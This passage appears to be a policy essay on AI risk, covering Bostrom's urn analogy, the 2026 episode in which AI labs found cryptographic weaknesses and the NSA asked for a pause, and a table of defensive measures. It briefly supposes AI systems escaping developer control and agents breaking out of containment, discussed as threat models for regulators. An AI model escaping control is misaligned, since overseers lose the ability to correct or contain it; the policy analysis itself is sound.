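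If restrictions can give defenders only a few months, their value depends on how defenders use the time. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose every delay, and they describe testing models before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders a head start. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A short delay helps a hospital a lot, but only if the hospital installs its security fixes in that time.

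The weak point of resilience is that somebody has to pay for it and organise it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. Restricting a few companies is easier. In May they could not point to any concrete federal action, even on measures both camps support, such as audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers.

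### Bostrom's urn

Resilience also requires that society survives the first disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people can't put any ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

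Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Building one takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but physicists did not know that until they had done the physics. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass.

His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless people change how the world is run. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Today police can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it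 is false. He described four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons that people can make at home |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that seems safe for the attacker |
| 2b | Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | A much worse version of global warming |
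| 0 | The technology has a hidden danger, and nobody intends the harm | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the Earth |

Bostrom discusses Teller's fear of igniting the atmosphere and the Castle Bravo miscalculation under type 0. AI that helped untrained people make biological weapons would belong to type 1. An AI system that permanently escaped its developers' control would fit type 0 best.

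He considers four remedies. Halting technological progress seems unrealistic to him, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would not help enough against type 1. If one person in a million wanted mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and converting 90% of them would still leave 800.

That leaves far more effective policing and global government. Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while software watches for signs that somebody is building a weapon. He accepts that such a system could make a tyranny permanent, which would itself be a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that freer rivals help undermine totalitarian states, and a world government would have no rivals.

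The urn is also a questionable model of invention. If every draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in 1,000 draws would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, and it would keep rising towards certainty with more draws. But inventions affect one another. For example, a new vaccine can make an old virus less dangerous. If the chance started at 1 in 100 and halved with each draw, the chance of ever drawing a black ball would stay below 2%. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth. The lack of black balls so far doesn't settle it, because only survivors can look back at the record.

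This makes the hypothesis a poor basis for putting cameras on everyone, but it does give governments good reason to ask whether society would survive the worst plausible first accident with each technology. Aviation engineers could learn from the Comet crashes because they and the other airliners they had built were still there afterwards.

### Should AI companies stop breaking codes?

At the end of 2026, the United States faced a smaller version of this decision. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it.

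*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government they were advancing faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted them to leave further work to small teams that coordinate closely with it. One fear was that China might steal the results.

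The public first heard about a different discovery. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The main attack in these papers needs a quantum computer, and at the key sizes people use, it is much slower than existing attacks. Rumours had made it sound far worse. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi quotes a critic who blamed the panic on Anthropic for keeping the papers secret for weeks. Like many others, the critic did not know that other findings did affect codes in use.

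On 2 December the NSA called the new discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". A joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies said that AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. These statements are compatible, because replacing cryptography takes years and thieves can copy encrypted data now and read it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb for this. Data is at risk if

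x + y > z

where x is how many years it must stay secret, y is how many years the switch to better codes will take, and z is how many years attackers need to break the old ones. Suppose medical records must stay secret for 20 years, the switch takes two and attackers need ten. Then 22 is greater than 10, and the records are at risk. A research pause might increase z a little, and a faster switch reduces y, but neither can protect records that somebody has already copied and will eventually be able to read.

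In their statement, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards so that their models don't help people develop new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to the new codes by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The statement does not mention a pause. AFP, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026), took it to mean that the companies' tests were continuing. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

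The statement quotes Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to protect systems in use, but opposes slowing research. She argues that people come to trust codes that have survived attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

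Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser, since a third could presumably do the same. This is weaker evidence that a Chinese laboratory could, because OpenAI and Anthropic have similar resources and the best models. If Chinese models are six months to a year behind, as the security engineer Rescorla estimates, a pause would do little to delay Chinese discoveries unless those depended on stolen American work. A pause would also leave defenders knowing less about which codes to replace. Goldwasser has the better case here, provided the companies can keep their results from being stolen.

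Her case is strong partly because a replacement already exists. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first codes designed to resist quantum computers in 2024, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect them, so preparing for one danger partly protected people against another. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes that cryptographers always plan for their codes to become obsolete. Nobody has a comparable fallback ready for pathogens or for AI systems that resist control, so the argument for unrestricted research doesn't automatically extend to those.

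The NSA's request had all three marks of extraordinary action: it came before any known attack, restricted researchers rather than thieves, and was secret. It was a mild case, because it was only a request. VandeHei approves of the cooperation but reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he likens to secret regulation. Governments have good reasons to keep a method of attack secret, but hiding the rules for blocking a model is harder to justify, because outsiders then can't tell how often the government stops something harmless.

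### Acting without knowing the answer

| Measure | If AI mainly enlarges known threats | If AI systems can be a new source of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Shows which crimes are growing | Reveals bad behaviour while it is still minor |
| Repairing software faster | Protects against criminals | Protects against agents that break out |
| Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early | Useful | Useful |
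| Inspecting companies' internal tests | Of some use | Essential, since harm can start before release |
| Delaying a release so defenders can prepare | Useful if they do prepare | Not enough on its own |
| Restricting open models | Expensive, and may gain only months | Justified only if it buys time that people can use |
| An international halt to superintelligence | Very hard to justify | Possibly necessary if a first failure would be final |

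The first three measures are worth paying for whichever answer is right. AI also makes repair easier, and more than 100 companies say in their letter that it is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Inspecting internal tests is nearly as easy to defend after July, because it costs far less than a ban. The case for the last two measures depends heavily on which answer is right and whether other countries would cooperate.

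*Radical Optionality* proposes that governments prepare for the harder decisions without making them yet. They would build capable regulators, give them flexible powers and make sure they get the information they need. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on AI companies would be negligible. This is sensible if the warning comes early enough for regulators to use those powers. But Narayanan and Kapoor fear flexible powers, so a legislature should say in advance what evidence would trigger them and when they expire.

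The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 experts who assessed Anthropic's papers, applies the same idea to codes. It recommends systems in which people can quickly replace one code with another, and standards based on several kinds of mathematics, even if some are less efficient. It also wants AI companies to report which codes they failed to break and how hard they tried. Incident reports for AI agents could likewise cover failed attempts to escape and the effort behind them, because a regulator who hears only about successful escapes can't tell whether containment is getting better or worse.
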